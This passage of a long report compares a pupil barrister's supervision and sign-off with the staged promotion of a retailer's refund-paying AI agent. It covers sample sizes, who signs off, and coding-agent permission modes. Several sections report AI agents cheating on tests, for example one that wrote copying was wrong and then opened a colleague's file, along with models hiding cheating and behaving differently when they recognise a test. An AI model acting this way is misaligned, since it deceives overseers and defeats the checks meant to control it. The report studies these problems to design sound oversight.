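The agent should also not change while the retailer counts corrections. Pooling all four windows gives 19 corrections in 200 cases, or 9.5%, which overstates the agent's current correction rate if it has improved. The last window alone has too few cases. The retailer should therefore let the agent learn first, then freeze its configuration (the model version, instructions, tools and memory) and start a new count.

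### How many cases are enough

Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of small refunds wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and each case is independent, the chance that *n* cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer needs a sample large enough that an agent with an error rate of 1% would get through it without a mistake no more than 5% of the time:

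0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The agent therefore needs 299 correct cases in a row. For other error rates, the number needed is about three divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct cases in a row.

The retailer must choose the sample before looking at the results. If it restarts the count after every mistake and waits for 299 correct cases in a row, almost any agent will eventually pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would need about 1,900 cases on average, a little more than a week of small refunds.

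A single mistake should not necessarily mean failure. An agent with a true error rate of only 0.2% would fail the 299-case test 45% of the time. The retailer can allow some mistakes if it uses a larger sample, and the table gives the sample sizes that provide the same assurance that the error rate is below 1%.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Small refunds (1,600 a week) | Larger refunds (380 a week) | Account closures (20 a week) |
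|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 15 weeks |
| 1 | 473 | 2.1 days | 8.7 days | 24 weeks |
| 2 | 628 | 2.7 days | 11.6 days | 31 weeks |

With 628 cases and two errors allowed, the agent with a 0.2% error rate passes 87% of the time. That seems a better test for small refunds, since it needs less than three days of cases. The retailer should still spread the cases over several weeks to catch unusual periods. For account closures, the same test would take more than seven months, which is another reason to leave them at the draft stage.

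A pupil supervisor could never collect this much evidence, because a pupil might draft only a few dozen substantial documents in six months, and no two would be alike. But the larger sample supports a conclusion about future refunds only if staff notice the mistakes in front of them and certain other assumptions hold.

The formula treats the cases as independent, and they may not be. An agent that misunderstands one brand's warranty will probably get every complaint about that brand wrong. If the agent got cases right or wrong in groups of ten, 299 cases would carry roughly as much information as 30 independent ones. A sample with no errors would then show only that the error rate was below about 9.5%. Sampling across brands, types of complaint and weeks reduces this problem.

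The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A new product range, a new kind of fraud or a change to the model could make that false. It assumes too that the agent will behave the same way when nobody is checking. Observed cases cannot establish this, however many there are, because they only show how the agent behaves when it is being checked.

### A pupil who cheated in an exercise

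Supervisors of people rely on the same assumption, and it sometimes fails. Legal Futures' *Pupil suspended for cheating in training exercise* describes a pupil who started in the autumn of 2023. That November her supervisor asked her to write a skeleton argument, a written outline of the case a barrister will make in court. He had taken the exercise from one of his own real cases, and he was abroad while she worked on it. She opened the case file in his room without permission, later explaining that she wanted to check how the papers were arranged, and came across the skeleton argument he had written.

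She sent him her draft without mentioning this, and he immediately noticed many similarities. At a meeting, she told chambers that she had flicked through the original but had not used it. Chambers required her to report herself to the regulator, and in that report too she understated how much she had relied on the original. She admitted the truth only after a further meeting. Chambers ended the pupillage, and a disciplinary tribunal suspended her for 18 months. Dishonesty normally leads to disbarment, but the tribunal found exceptional circumstances, including her youth, her feelings of inadequacy and her remorse. It also noted references that confirmed the misconduct was "completely out of character".

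The supervisor discovered the copying because he had written the original. If he had set a question nobody had an answer to, he might have thought she was unusually good at drafting.

The retailer could make a similar mistake at the observe stage, when it compares the agent's log with staff decisions. If the agent can open a customer's record after staff have decided the case, it can copy their decision, and near-perfect agreement won't show that it can decide cases itself. Old cases carry the same risk because the file usually includes the outcome. The retailer should therefore hide each decision until the agent has recorded its own.

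### How often AI agents cheat in tests

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a position much like the pupil's. Each test gives the agent a hard assignment, makes clear from the context that it should do its own work, and includes a clue that leads to an answer or other forbidden help. An agent that finds the clue has cheated only if it follows it to the answer.

In one test, a manager assesses an agent's ability by having it design a protein that binds to a given target. A leftover log shows where a colleague has stored successful designs. In one run, after a checker had rejected seven attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the model located the colleague's file. It wrote that it should not look at the file because using someone else's work would misrepresent its own capabilities, but it opened the file with its next command.

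Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents on ten categories of task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. One category, which measures how far an agent bends its estimates towards the user's views, uses a different kind of score. The tests are harsher than most real work, and some make honest success impossible. For example, one asks the agent to count the pieces in a jigsaw, but its checker rejects the true number. The rates therefore do not predict how often an agent would cheat on refunds, but they do show that many agents will take a forbidden shortcut when honest work keeps failing.

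Models also cheat in tests that weren't designed to tempt them. Britain's AI Security Institute reviewed its evaluations of how well models carry out cyberattacks and found that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked, so a retailer is unlikely to learn much by asking its agent whether it followed the rules.

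The findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues compared two older models with newer ones on four kinds of task. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models. Both could be right, since a more capable agent finds more opportunities to cheat, while its training affects whether it takes them. Either way, a retailer cannot assume that a newer model will be more honest.

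### Recognising a test

An agent might also behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to judge whether transcripts of AI models at work came from tests (413 transcripts) or real use (333), using the questions that worked best for each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher still.

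These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the question draws attention to the possibility. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and a retailer that searched its agent's written reasoning for the word "test" would miss those cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

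It is less clear how often models act on what they recognise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. This pattern is worrying because it makes a model look safer in tests than it is. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' behaviour changed only slightly when they voiced such awareness, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between contexts.

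In *CheatBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more often in runs where they expressed a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in other runs (62.3%). This suggests that agents cannot be relied on to behave well even when they suspect a test. It does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, since the most obvious bait may provoke both.

Together, these studies show that current models can often recognise tests, but that the effect on their behaviour varies with the model and the situation. The retailer cannot tell from them how its own agent is affected, so it has to test whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

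### Conduct and character

Chambers ended a pupillage over an exercise that would never have reached a court and had harmed no client. Barristers take such conduct seriously because they treat it as evidence of character. Someone who hides a shortcut from her supervisor might also hide an awkward document from a judge. If a pupil who has been called to the Bar cheats, even in an internal assessment, the Bar Standards Board requires the pupil or someone else in the organisation to report it.

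The inference is reasonable because a person carries the same memories, habits and loyalties from one situation to the next. A pupil also has a career to lose and will usually remember being caught. The inference can still be wrong. The people who wrote this pupil's references knew her well, and her earlier good conduct had given them no warning.

With a model, the inference is much weaker, because small changes in the situation can produce large changes in conduct. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of the board games that Phan and colleagues set and in all of the professional assignments, such as preparing documents for a client. Someone who had watched only the board games would have wrongly concluded that it rarely cheated. In a separate chess test, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% when the researchers asked it to show its ability against other players instead of asking it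 to beat the best chess programs. The test was otherwise identical.

The software around a model also affects how it behaves. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, had an average cheating rate of 41.6% in Meta's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose system. Staff who had come to trust the model in one system would have had no grounds for trusting it in the other. A sign-off should therefore cover the whole configuration of model and software, and only for a particular kind of work.

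The protein example also shows the risk of relying on what an agent writes about its principles. Claude Opus 5 wrote that copying would be wrong and immediately afterwards opened the file. If a pupil had said the same thing, a supervisor would have taken it as some evidence of what she would do next.

Past conduct is still useful evidence. An agent that cheats in 11% of varied and tempting situations is a better choice than one that cheats in 78%. Instructions can also reduce cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47.4% to 2.8%, though Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. If the retailer uses such a reminder, the agent's permanent instructions should include it, because a reminder that appeared only during the trial would make the agent look more honest than it will be in service.

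### Testing for a difference

One of the retailer's advantages over a pupil supervisor is that it can observe the agent on real cases, which give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in handcrafted tests, in simulations of ordinary use and in actual use. On all three measures, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in actual use, much closer than the rates in the handcrafted tests. A factor of 2.6 is still a noticeable difference, so the complaints the retailer actually receives are a better test than even a good simulation.

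Even real cases can leave clues that a person will check the agent's work. At the draft stage, the agent has no payment tool, so it could work out that a person will read what it writes. At the approval stage, it has the same payment tool it will use under monitoring, but the payment system holds each request for approval. If the tool gives the same response at the approval and monitoring stages, the agent has less reason to behave differently between them. Evidence from the approval stage is therefore better than evidence from drafting, and the retailer should collect a full sample there before it stops checking every small refund.

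The retailer can also give the agent the same case twice with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a pupil. In one version, the instructions would say that a member of staff will review the decision. In the other, they would say that the decision takes effect immediately, although the tools would be copies that cannot pay anyone. Models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the retailer should also run some cases twice with identical instructions to see how much the decisions vary by chance.

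If the decisions agreed in all of 299 such pairs, the retailer could be 95% confident, by the same arithmetic as before, that mentioning a reviewer changes fewer than 1% of decisions. That would be useful evidence about that one clue, but the agent might still respond to others the retailer had not thought to vary, such as the time of day or a customer's name that looks invented.

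## Who signs off, who grants the permission and who answers for it

Suppose the refund agent has handled 628 small refunds with no more than two errors, and its decisions stay the same whether or not its instructions mention a reviewer. Somebody at the retailer still has to decide that this evidence is enough, somebody has to connect the payment tool, and somebody has to answer for any payments the agent then makes to the wrong people. One manager may do all of this in a small company, but in pupillage the work is shared by four parties who look at different evidence.

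### What each party in pupillage can see

The supervisor sees the most of a pupil's work, and after six months of reading drafts knows whether the pupil repeats mistakes, admits to being lost and improves after criticism. But a supervisor with one pupil has little to compare that pupil with, and may have grown fond of them. The Bar Standards Board describes one organisation that tries to correct for this. Supervisors there write a formal appraisal every three months, and the head of pupillage reads each one, partly to keep the supervisors consistent with one another.

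The training organisation knows things about the work that the supervisor may not, such as what a particular hearing will involve and how many other cases the pupil has that week. A competent pupil can still be the wrong person for a hard case while the supervisor is abroad. The organisation mostly relies on the supervisor to judge the pupil's ability, although the Board also encourages it to collect opinions from clerks, solicitors, judges and clients.

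The regulator's staff can check that the pupil registered, finished the compulsory course and has a form with the right signature. This is clerical work, but it prevents chambers from sending an untrained pupil to court by private arrangement. The Board also makes training organisations keep pupils' training records for at least five years, so it can ask later what a supervisor relied on.

The people who mark the ethics exam know nothing about the candidates, so they cannot favour anyone. They can also catch a pupil who has picked up bad habits from a supervisor. But they see only what a pupil writes in three hours with the Handbook open, so the pupil who copied her supervisor's skeleton argument might still have given them an excellent answer about copying.

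These checks are less independent than they look, because the training organisation and the regulator both depend on the supervisor's opinion of the pupil's work. If that opinion is wrong, the exam may reveal the mistake, but only if it concerns ethics.

Larger employers can separate the person who oversees the daily work from the person who signs. The Government Legal Department, which has about 1,500 lawyers, tried this with pupils who started in autumn 2017. "Seat supervisors" taught and oversaw the pupils day to day. Three experienced pupil supervisors, usually senior lawyers from another part of the department, each followed three pupils by reading their work diaries and talking to the pupils and their seat supervisors. They then told a training principal whether each pupil had completed the period satisfactorily. The department thought this made training more consistent. The disadvantage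 is that the person who signs relies partly on someone else's account. The regulator's panel in the *Ekperigin* case had defended the signature because it rests on direct observation.

### The same decisions for an AI agent

The retailer could divide the decisions in a similar way.

| Decision | In pupillage | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work good enough? | Pupil supervisor | The head of the refunds team, who has seen the reviewed cases |
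| May it do this work here and now? | Training organisation | The head of customer service, who knows how many staff are free to monitor it |
| Does it receive the power to act? | Bar Standards Board | The manager of the payment system, who issues the key and sets its limits |
| Does it meet a standard that outsiders apply? | Ethics examiners | An assessor who works for neither the team nor the supplier |

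The company that developed the underlying model does not appear in the table. It is more like the university or the vocational course, because it has trained and tested the model in general but has not seen the retailer's cases.

The outside assessor is the party most likely to be missing, since a retailer does not normally need anyone's permission to connect an agent to its own payment system. The other three roles easily fall to one department. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agents that the Singapore office of the accountancy firm PwC built to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is suitable and is accountable for responsible use. A risk team advises on controls and access, the unit that built the agents monitors them, and the people who use the drafts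 check them. These roles are distinct, but PwC's own staff fill them all. That seems adequate for internal drafts that somebody reads before use, but an agent that pays strangers without waiting for approval needs more independent scrutiny.

IMDA's guide also has a good example of separating the power to act from the rest. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. The credential resembles a provisional practising certificate, except that it lasts for one payroll run and the agent cannot ignore it. This description comes from Terminal 3, which sells this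 kind of technology.

Before issuing the key, the manager of the retailer's payment system would check that the configuration is the one the team tested and that the software enforces the limits of £50 an order and £8,000 a day. The manager would not need to judge whether the refunds were right. The assessor could take 100 of the 628 cases at random and decide them afresh, without seeing what the agent or the staff had decided. If the staff had overlooked errors in 3% of the cases, about 19, the assessor would have a better than 95% chance of coming across at least one. At two minutes a case, the review would take a little over three hours. If no outsider is available, someone from the accounts department could do it, provided their own results do not depend on the agent's promotion.

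Some permissions need fewer than four people to agree. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts its agents into five levels. Lower-level agents go through a quick review, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to the company's systems architects and, where appropriate, are tested. Similarly, the head of the refunds team could decide alone to move the agent from observing to drafting, since staff would still check everything before a customer saw it.

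### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue an agent with an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest of their five levels at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata before working with it.

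To obtain one, the agent's developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, together with an "autonomy case". Feng and colleagues base this on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case sets out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. An autonomy case would have the same parts but would aim to show that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher.

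For the refund agent at the approval stage, the objective might be that no payment leaves without a person's consent. The argument would be that the payment system holds every payment, whatever the agent does. The evidence could include a log of attempts to get a payment past the hold. The case would apply only to this retailer's payment system and this configuration. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case.

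A certificate of this kind would cover how the agent behaves towards its user, not the quality of its work. An agent that always asks for approval could propose the wrong refund every time. The retailer would therefore still need the head of the refunds team to certify the agent's competence.

Testing for autonomy is also harder than it sounds. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user provides approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The tester then assigns an autonomy level based on the kind of help the agent needed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could take five rounds, although starting at the level that seems most likely can save time.

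A deeper difficulty is that an agent may need help either because it waits for permission or because it performs poorly. An agent that pays refunds without asking anyone and gets a third of them wrong would fail the first round, but it might reach the required success rate once a user started rejecting its mistakes. The tester could then certify it as an agent that works with an approver, although it had never sought approval. A tester who wants to establish a ceiling would do better to try to make the agent exceed it.

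Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a user's simple approval, and conclude that the risks are similar in practice. If the user approves without reading, the lower level on the second agent's certificate gives little protection. They list this rubber-stamping among the questions they have not solved.

Certifying agents would also raise commercial problems. A supplier that sold a refund agent to 500 retailers might need 500 certificates, because each retailer would have its own instructions and tools. A company that charged fees to certify agents could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The Bar Standards Board does not face this pressure, because a pupil who dislikes its decision cannot get a barrister's practising certificate from anyone else.

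### How reliable a supervisor's signature is

Both the Bar and any retailer that copies it rely on supervisors to refuse sign-off when they should. The Bar Standards Board asks to be told whenever a supervisor does not sign off a pupil, so it should be able to count refusals, but its manual gives no figure. Even a known refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate close to zero could mean that chambers choose pupils well or that supervisors are lenient.

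In medicine, researchers call the same problem "failure to fail". *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* (Scarff, Bearman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2016 survey of dermatologists in Australia who supervise trainees. Six of the 48 who answered the question (12.5%) admitted that in the previous year they had avoided giving a trainee a deserved failing result. Eight of 45 (18%) admitted giving a higher mark than the work merited. Fewer than half of the 135 eligible supervisors replied.

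These are shares of supervisors, not trainees. Some of the 48 may have had no failing trainee that year, so the share among those who faced the decision could be higher.

The supervisors also rated how uncomfortable they found 20 situations, from 1 (no discomfort) to 5 (high discomfort). They were most uncomfortable, at an average of 3.71, warning a trainee that they would support the trainee's removal from the programme unless performance improved. The six who had failed to fail someone averaged 3.38 across all 20 situations, compared with 2.35 for the others. Six people are too few to show that discomfort caused the leniency, but the connection is plausible.

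Discomfort cannot be the whole explanation, though. Scarff and colleagues cite a simulation in which 17.7% of assessors passed a performance that experts considered clearly unsatisfactory, even though the assessors did not know the trainee and did not have to deliver the result in person. Some of those who passed it presumably missed the faults or had a lower standard.

The same figure gives a rough idea of how often assessors disagree. If 17.7% of them pass a performance and the rest fail it, two assessors chosen at random will disagree about 29% of the time (2 × 0.177 × 0.823). They would probably disagree more often about a borderline performance. They might disagree more often still about what medical educators call an entrustment decision, which is whether to let a trainee do a task with less supervision. That decision is closer to what a pupil supervisor certifies after six months,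 and it requires predicting how the trainee will perform as well as marking what they have done.

Other studies describe the pressures but measure them less well. Akhlaq, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students*, questioned 33 teachers in Pakistan, most of them in dentistry. Twenty-eight said that students with questionable performance were able to pass. Asked why, 13 chose institutional policies, nine social pressure and four sympathy. But on another question, only three agreed that institutional policies influence decisions to fail students, and 22 were neutral or did not know. The sample is small and the answers are not very consistent, so the study is better evidence that teachers notice the problem than of what causes it.

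It is also unclear whether experience makes assessors less lenient. In *Failure to fail*, Rudland and Rennie (2022) discuss research by Swails and colleagues, who found that junior staff gave fewer low evaluations than senior staff, and that low evaluations had become less common over 15 years. Rudland and Rennie point out that better teaching might explain some of that decline. Scarff and colleagues, however, found no significant connection between seniority and leniency.

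In *Exploring trainer and trainee emotional talk in narratives about workplace-based feedback processes*, a trainer describes rating a junior doctor satisfactory although she had prepared poorly for a discussion about treating heart failure. The trainer explained that the doctor was about to move on and that "it wasn't a disaster". A manager could easily reason the same way about an AI agent that no customer has complained about yet, particularly if the project is due to finish that month.

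How much an imperfect signature matters depends on who reaches the point of needing one. *Dutch dismissal practices* cites estimates that 4–7% of doctors training in internal medicine, and 18–21% of those in surgery and related specialties, struggle at least temporarily. Suppose that 10% of candidates are not ready, and that assessors pass 17.7% of those and all of the others. The share of unready people among those who pass is then:

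(0.10 × 0.177) / (0.10 × 0.177 + 0.90) ≈ 1.9%

If half of the candidates were not ready, 15% of those the same assessors signed off would not be ready. Pupils reach their first sign-off after universities, course providers and chambers have rejected most of their competitors. An agent set up last month may have undergone no selection except the choice of model, so the retailer needs stricter assessors than the Bar does to reach the same level of risk.

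A second signature helps if the second person judges independently. Two assessors who each passed 17.7% of unready candidates would both pass only 3.1% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If the second assessor only read the first one's summary, the figure would stay close to 17.7%. So the retailer's assessor should decide the 100 cases again instead of reviewing the team's report.

### The pressure to promote an agent

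Refusing to promote an agent is emotionally easier than refusing a pupil. The head of the refunds team does not have to face an upset colleague or worry about ending a career, and can run the test again next month. The pressure to promote the agent at the retailer is financial.

Chambers also have a financial interest in signing off a pupil, but the Bar Standards Board limits it. For 2026, chambers in London must ensure a pupil receives at least £25,863 over twelve months. Once pupils start to practise, their fees can count towards that minimum, so chambers save some money when a supervisor signs the first form. But chambers may recover no more than they have paid to top up the pupil's income, because the Board does not let them profit from a pupillage.

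The retailer has no such limit and keeps everything it saves. Moving small refunds from approval to monitoring would free about 27 hours of staff time a week. At £15 an hour, that would save about £400 a week, which would show up in the team's budget immediately. Suppose the agent really gets 9% of small refunds wrong, or 144 a week. If each were a mistaken payment of £25 that staff would otherwise have stopped, the retailer would lose £3,600 a week, about nine times what it saved. But these losses would be spread over many small payments to customers who have no reason to complain, so they might go unnoticed for months. A manager judged on staff costs would have a good reason to sign and little evidence afterwards that signing had been a mistake.

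Tired reviewers make this worse. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Under the promotion rule in Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice scheme, however, a low correction rate counts in the agent's favour. A rate of 2% could come from a good agent or from staff who have stopped reading. If the retailer does not know how many errors its reviewers notice, an agent could be promoted because its reviewers were careless, and even fewer people would then check its work.

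The retailer could borrow the Bar's approach by making sure that the people who decide do not gain from the decision. Neither the assessor nor the manager of the payment system should have a target for staff savings. A supplier that charges more for cases the agent completes alone should not certify that the agent is ready to work alone.

### Who answers for the agent's work

Official guidance holds people accountable for what agents do, but is less clear about which people. When the Singapore government presented the first version of IMDA's guide at Davos in January, MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), stressed that humans are ultimately accountable. The current version, from May 2026, places that accountability on the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them. IMDA suggests that leaders set the permitted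 uses and limits, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems.

These are groups, not individuals. IMDA also recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A retailer could follow that advice and record the customer service department, or even another AI agent, as responsible for the refund agent. The Bar Standards Board, by contrast, requires a named supervisor for every pupil and keeps a record of who will sign off each period. The Bar's rule is better for this purpose because, if the refund agent goes wrong, the retailer will want to ask whoever approved it why 628 cases seemed enough. If the record names only a department, there may be nobody who can answer.

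IMDA also recommends that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, a rule that would be useful at the retailer. A team leader who may approve refunds of up to £200 could not authorise an agent to pay £500, and the organisation would record each time someone delegated authority to an agent. Where an outside company supplies the agent, IMDA advises the organisation to settle in the contract who is responsible for what, and to reconsider the project if gaps remain. Data-protection authorities in France, Britain and Spain have also commented on agentic AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

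In June 2025, England's High Court of Justice considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that do not exist, *Ayinde v Haringey, Al-Haroun v Qatar* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. Under paragraph 8, the duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research. The court described this as "no different" from a lawyer's responsibility when relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister.

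The comparison with pupillage works well for drafts. A barrister who sends out a pupil's opinion cannot blame the pupil if it is wrong, and a member of staff who sends out the refund agent's reply is in the same position. The member of staff has a duty to check each reply, however good the agent usually is.

But the comparison covers only work that a qualified person can check before using it. A practising pupil who stands up in court acts before anyone can check, and is personally responsible for what they say. The Core Duties in the Board's Handbook bind pupils as they bind other barristers, including the duties to be honest and to provide a competent standard of work. A court can order a pupil who breaks those duties to pay the costs that the other side wasted, or refer the pupil to the regulator. It can also punish a lawyer for contempt, with up to two years in prison, for knowingly putting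 false material before it. (Carelessness is not enough for contempt.)

An agent has no money, career or liberty to lose. The retailer can switch it off to prevent further harm, but this does not punish the agent or give its victims anyone else to pursue. A pupil has a reason to be careful at a hearing the supervisor does not attend, because a serious mistake would have consequences for the pupil later, so the supervisor can rely partly on the pupil's caution. The retailer has no similar reason to expect caution from an agent and has to rely on limits and checks instead. A pupil who starts to practise also takes on some of the responsibility, whereas people remain responsible for all of an agent's work, however much it does alone.

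The supervisor's or employer's insurance covers a pupil's work during pupillage, so a client harmed by the pupil's negligence can claim from someone able to pay. A retailer would have to compensate its customers in any case, but it should find out whether its insurance covers losses from payments that no person approved.

One of the lawyers in the 2025 case was a pupil at the time. The High Court also asked the regulator to consider whether the people responsible for supervising her had met their obligations, how they had allocated work to her, and whether she was competent to do it. (Her chambers disputed her claim that they had supervised her poorly.) The judges warned heads of chambers and managing partners that future hearings of this kind would examine whether they had done enough to prevent the misuse of AI.

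The retailer could hold several people responsible in the same way, each for a different decision. The head of the refunds team would answer for the evidence, the manager of the payment system for the limits, and the head of customer service for having enough staff to monitor the agent. This requires a written record of who decided what, and for which configuration of the agent. Those people must also have been free to refuse. If a director has already announced the launch date, a junior employee's signature is weak evidence that the agent is ready, and it would be unfair to blame that employee afterwards.

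## Supervising an agent that is allowed to act

A provisional practising certificate lets a pupil act for clients, but the Bar Standards Board expects supervisors to give the role enough time during this practising period as well as before it. The Board does not set a number of hours. Each training organisation decides how pupils and supervisors spend time together, and must be able to show the Board how it keeps the standard of supervision high.

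Nobody can vet a practising pupil's words in court, but much of the pupil's work is written, and a supervisor can read it before it goes out. Similarly, the retailer can still check as many small refunds as it likes while the refund agent is under monitoring.

### The Ayinde case

In 2025 the High Court asked the regulator to examine the supervision of a pupil who had written a document that anyone could have checked in advance. Her client had sought housing from the London Borough of Haringey. The council decided that he was not in priority need, and he went to court because it would not house him while it reviewed that decision, according to *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). Haringey Law Centre, a charity with few staff and many cases, represented him and instructed the pupil to write the grounds, which are the written case that the council had acted unlawfully. She wrote them in her practising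 period, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers whose barrister later represented the law centre.

The grounds cited five judgments that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to house people during such a review, although the Act only allows them to.

The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases. The law centre's solicitor and a paralegal both asked the pupil for copies that day, but she never supplied any. A second letter, on 18 February, said plainly that the cases did not exist. On 4 March the pupil sent the paralegal a draft reply, said that she was still learning, and asked for the paralegal or the law centre's solicitor to review it. The solicitor told the paralegal to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. In the reply,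 the law centre called the false citations "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. A count of corrections would include this letter as reviewed and changed, even though the solicitor changed only the pronouns.

In April, Mr Justice Ritchie rejected the pupil's explanation that she had copied a citation from her own list of cases. He found that she and the law centre had behaved improperly and unreasonably, and ordered each to pay the council £2,000. He could not determine whether she had used AI.

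She denied using AI tools for legal research, then said in a later statement that she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. The High Court concluded that either she had deliberately included false citations, or she had used generative AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court, so the judges held that the threshold for starting contempt proceedings was met. They did not find that she had committed contempt, only that she may have.

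Her account of her supervision is also unproven. She told the court that she had little formal supervision in her first six months and none in her second, when she had a very busy practice of her own, and that nobody had checked any of her written work. The director of her chambers sent an email disputing that her supervision had been inadequate. The judges sought no further evidence on the point.

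The court decided against contempt proceedings partly because the barrister was very junior and had apparently been working beyond her competence. Proceedings against her alone also could not have resolved the questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her, signed off her pupillage and allocated work to her. The court therefore referred both her conduct and her supervision to the Bar Standards Board.

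Neither the Board nor a disciplinary tribunal appears to have published an outcome by December 2026. Kingsley Napley's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026), a law firm's June review of such cases, mentions none. The Bar Standards Board (2026) did issue guidance on AI in May 2026, partly in response to the judgment. It told barristers to treat AI agents as high-risk and approach them with "absolute caution", as Taddia (2026) reported in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* for the legal news service Law360. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* describes a 2026 decision in which an immigration tribunal considered two more cases of false authorities and whether the people responsible had supervised the work adequately.

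One bad case is weak evidence about pupillage in general. According to the Bar Council's *Pupils positive about pupillage with incidents of bullying and harassment falling* (2026), 83% of the pupils who answered its annual survey had a positive experience overall, although those in their second six months were more negative. Only 30% of pupils answered, and overall satisfaction does not measure supervision.

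### Who noticed the errors

Checking the citations would have taken a few minutes on the National Archives' free website of judgments. The law centre did not routinely check the cases that barristers cited. Its staff relied on specialists, and it had not occurred to them that a barrister would cite a case that did not exist. If the pupil's account is right, her supervisor did not check the citations either. The council's solicitor, who had a professional reason to find fault with the document, did check them.

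The refund agent has no such opponent. Customers will complain about mistaken refusals far more often than about mistaken payments, so a retailer that adjusts the agent only in response to complaints could make it steadily more generous without noticing.

The case also shows why records should be kept. The pupil told the High Court that a senior member of her chambers had advised her to delete her list of cases and use a recognised legal search engine instead. She did so, and could then not produce the list or explain where its contents had come from. It was sensible to recommend the search engine, but deleting the list removed evidence of what had gone wrong. The retailer should store the agent's logs, including the instructions and documents behind each decision, where neither the refunds team nor the agent can delete them.

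### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A bad command can delete work or expose passwords, so users have to decide what the agent may do without asking.

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Users can also turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks actions before they run and blocks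 those it judges dangerous.

| Option | Check before an action | Closest of the four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user approves or rejects it | Act with approval |
| Sandbox | None, but the agent can reach only what the user has allowed | Act under monitoring, within limits |
| Auto mode | An AI classifier allows or blocks it | Act under monitoring, with an added check |
| Skip all requests | None | No equivalent, since monitoring requires limits |

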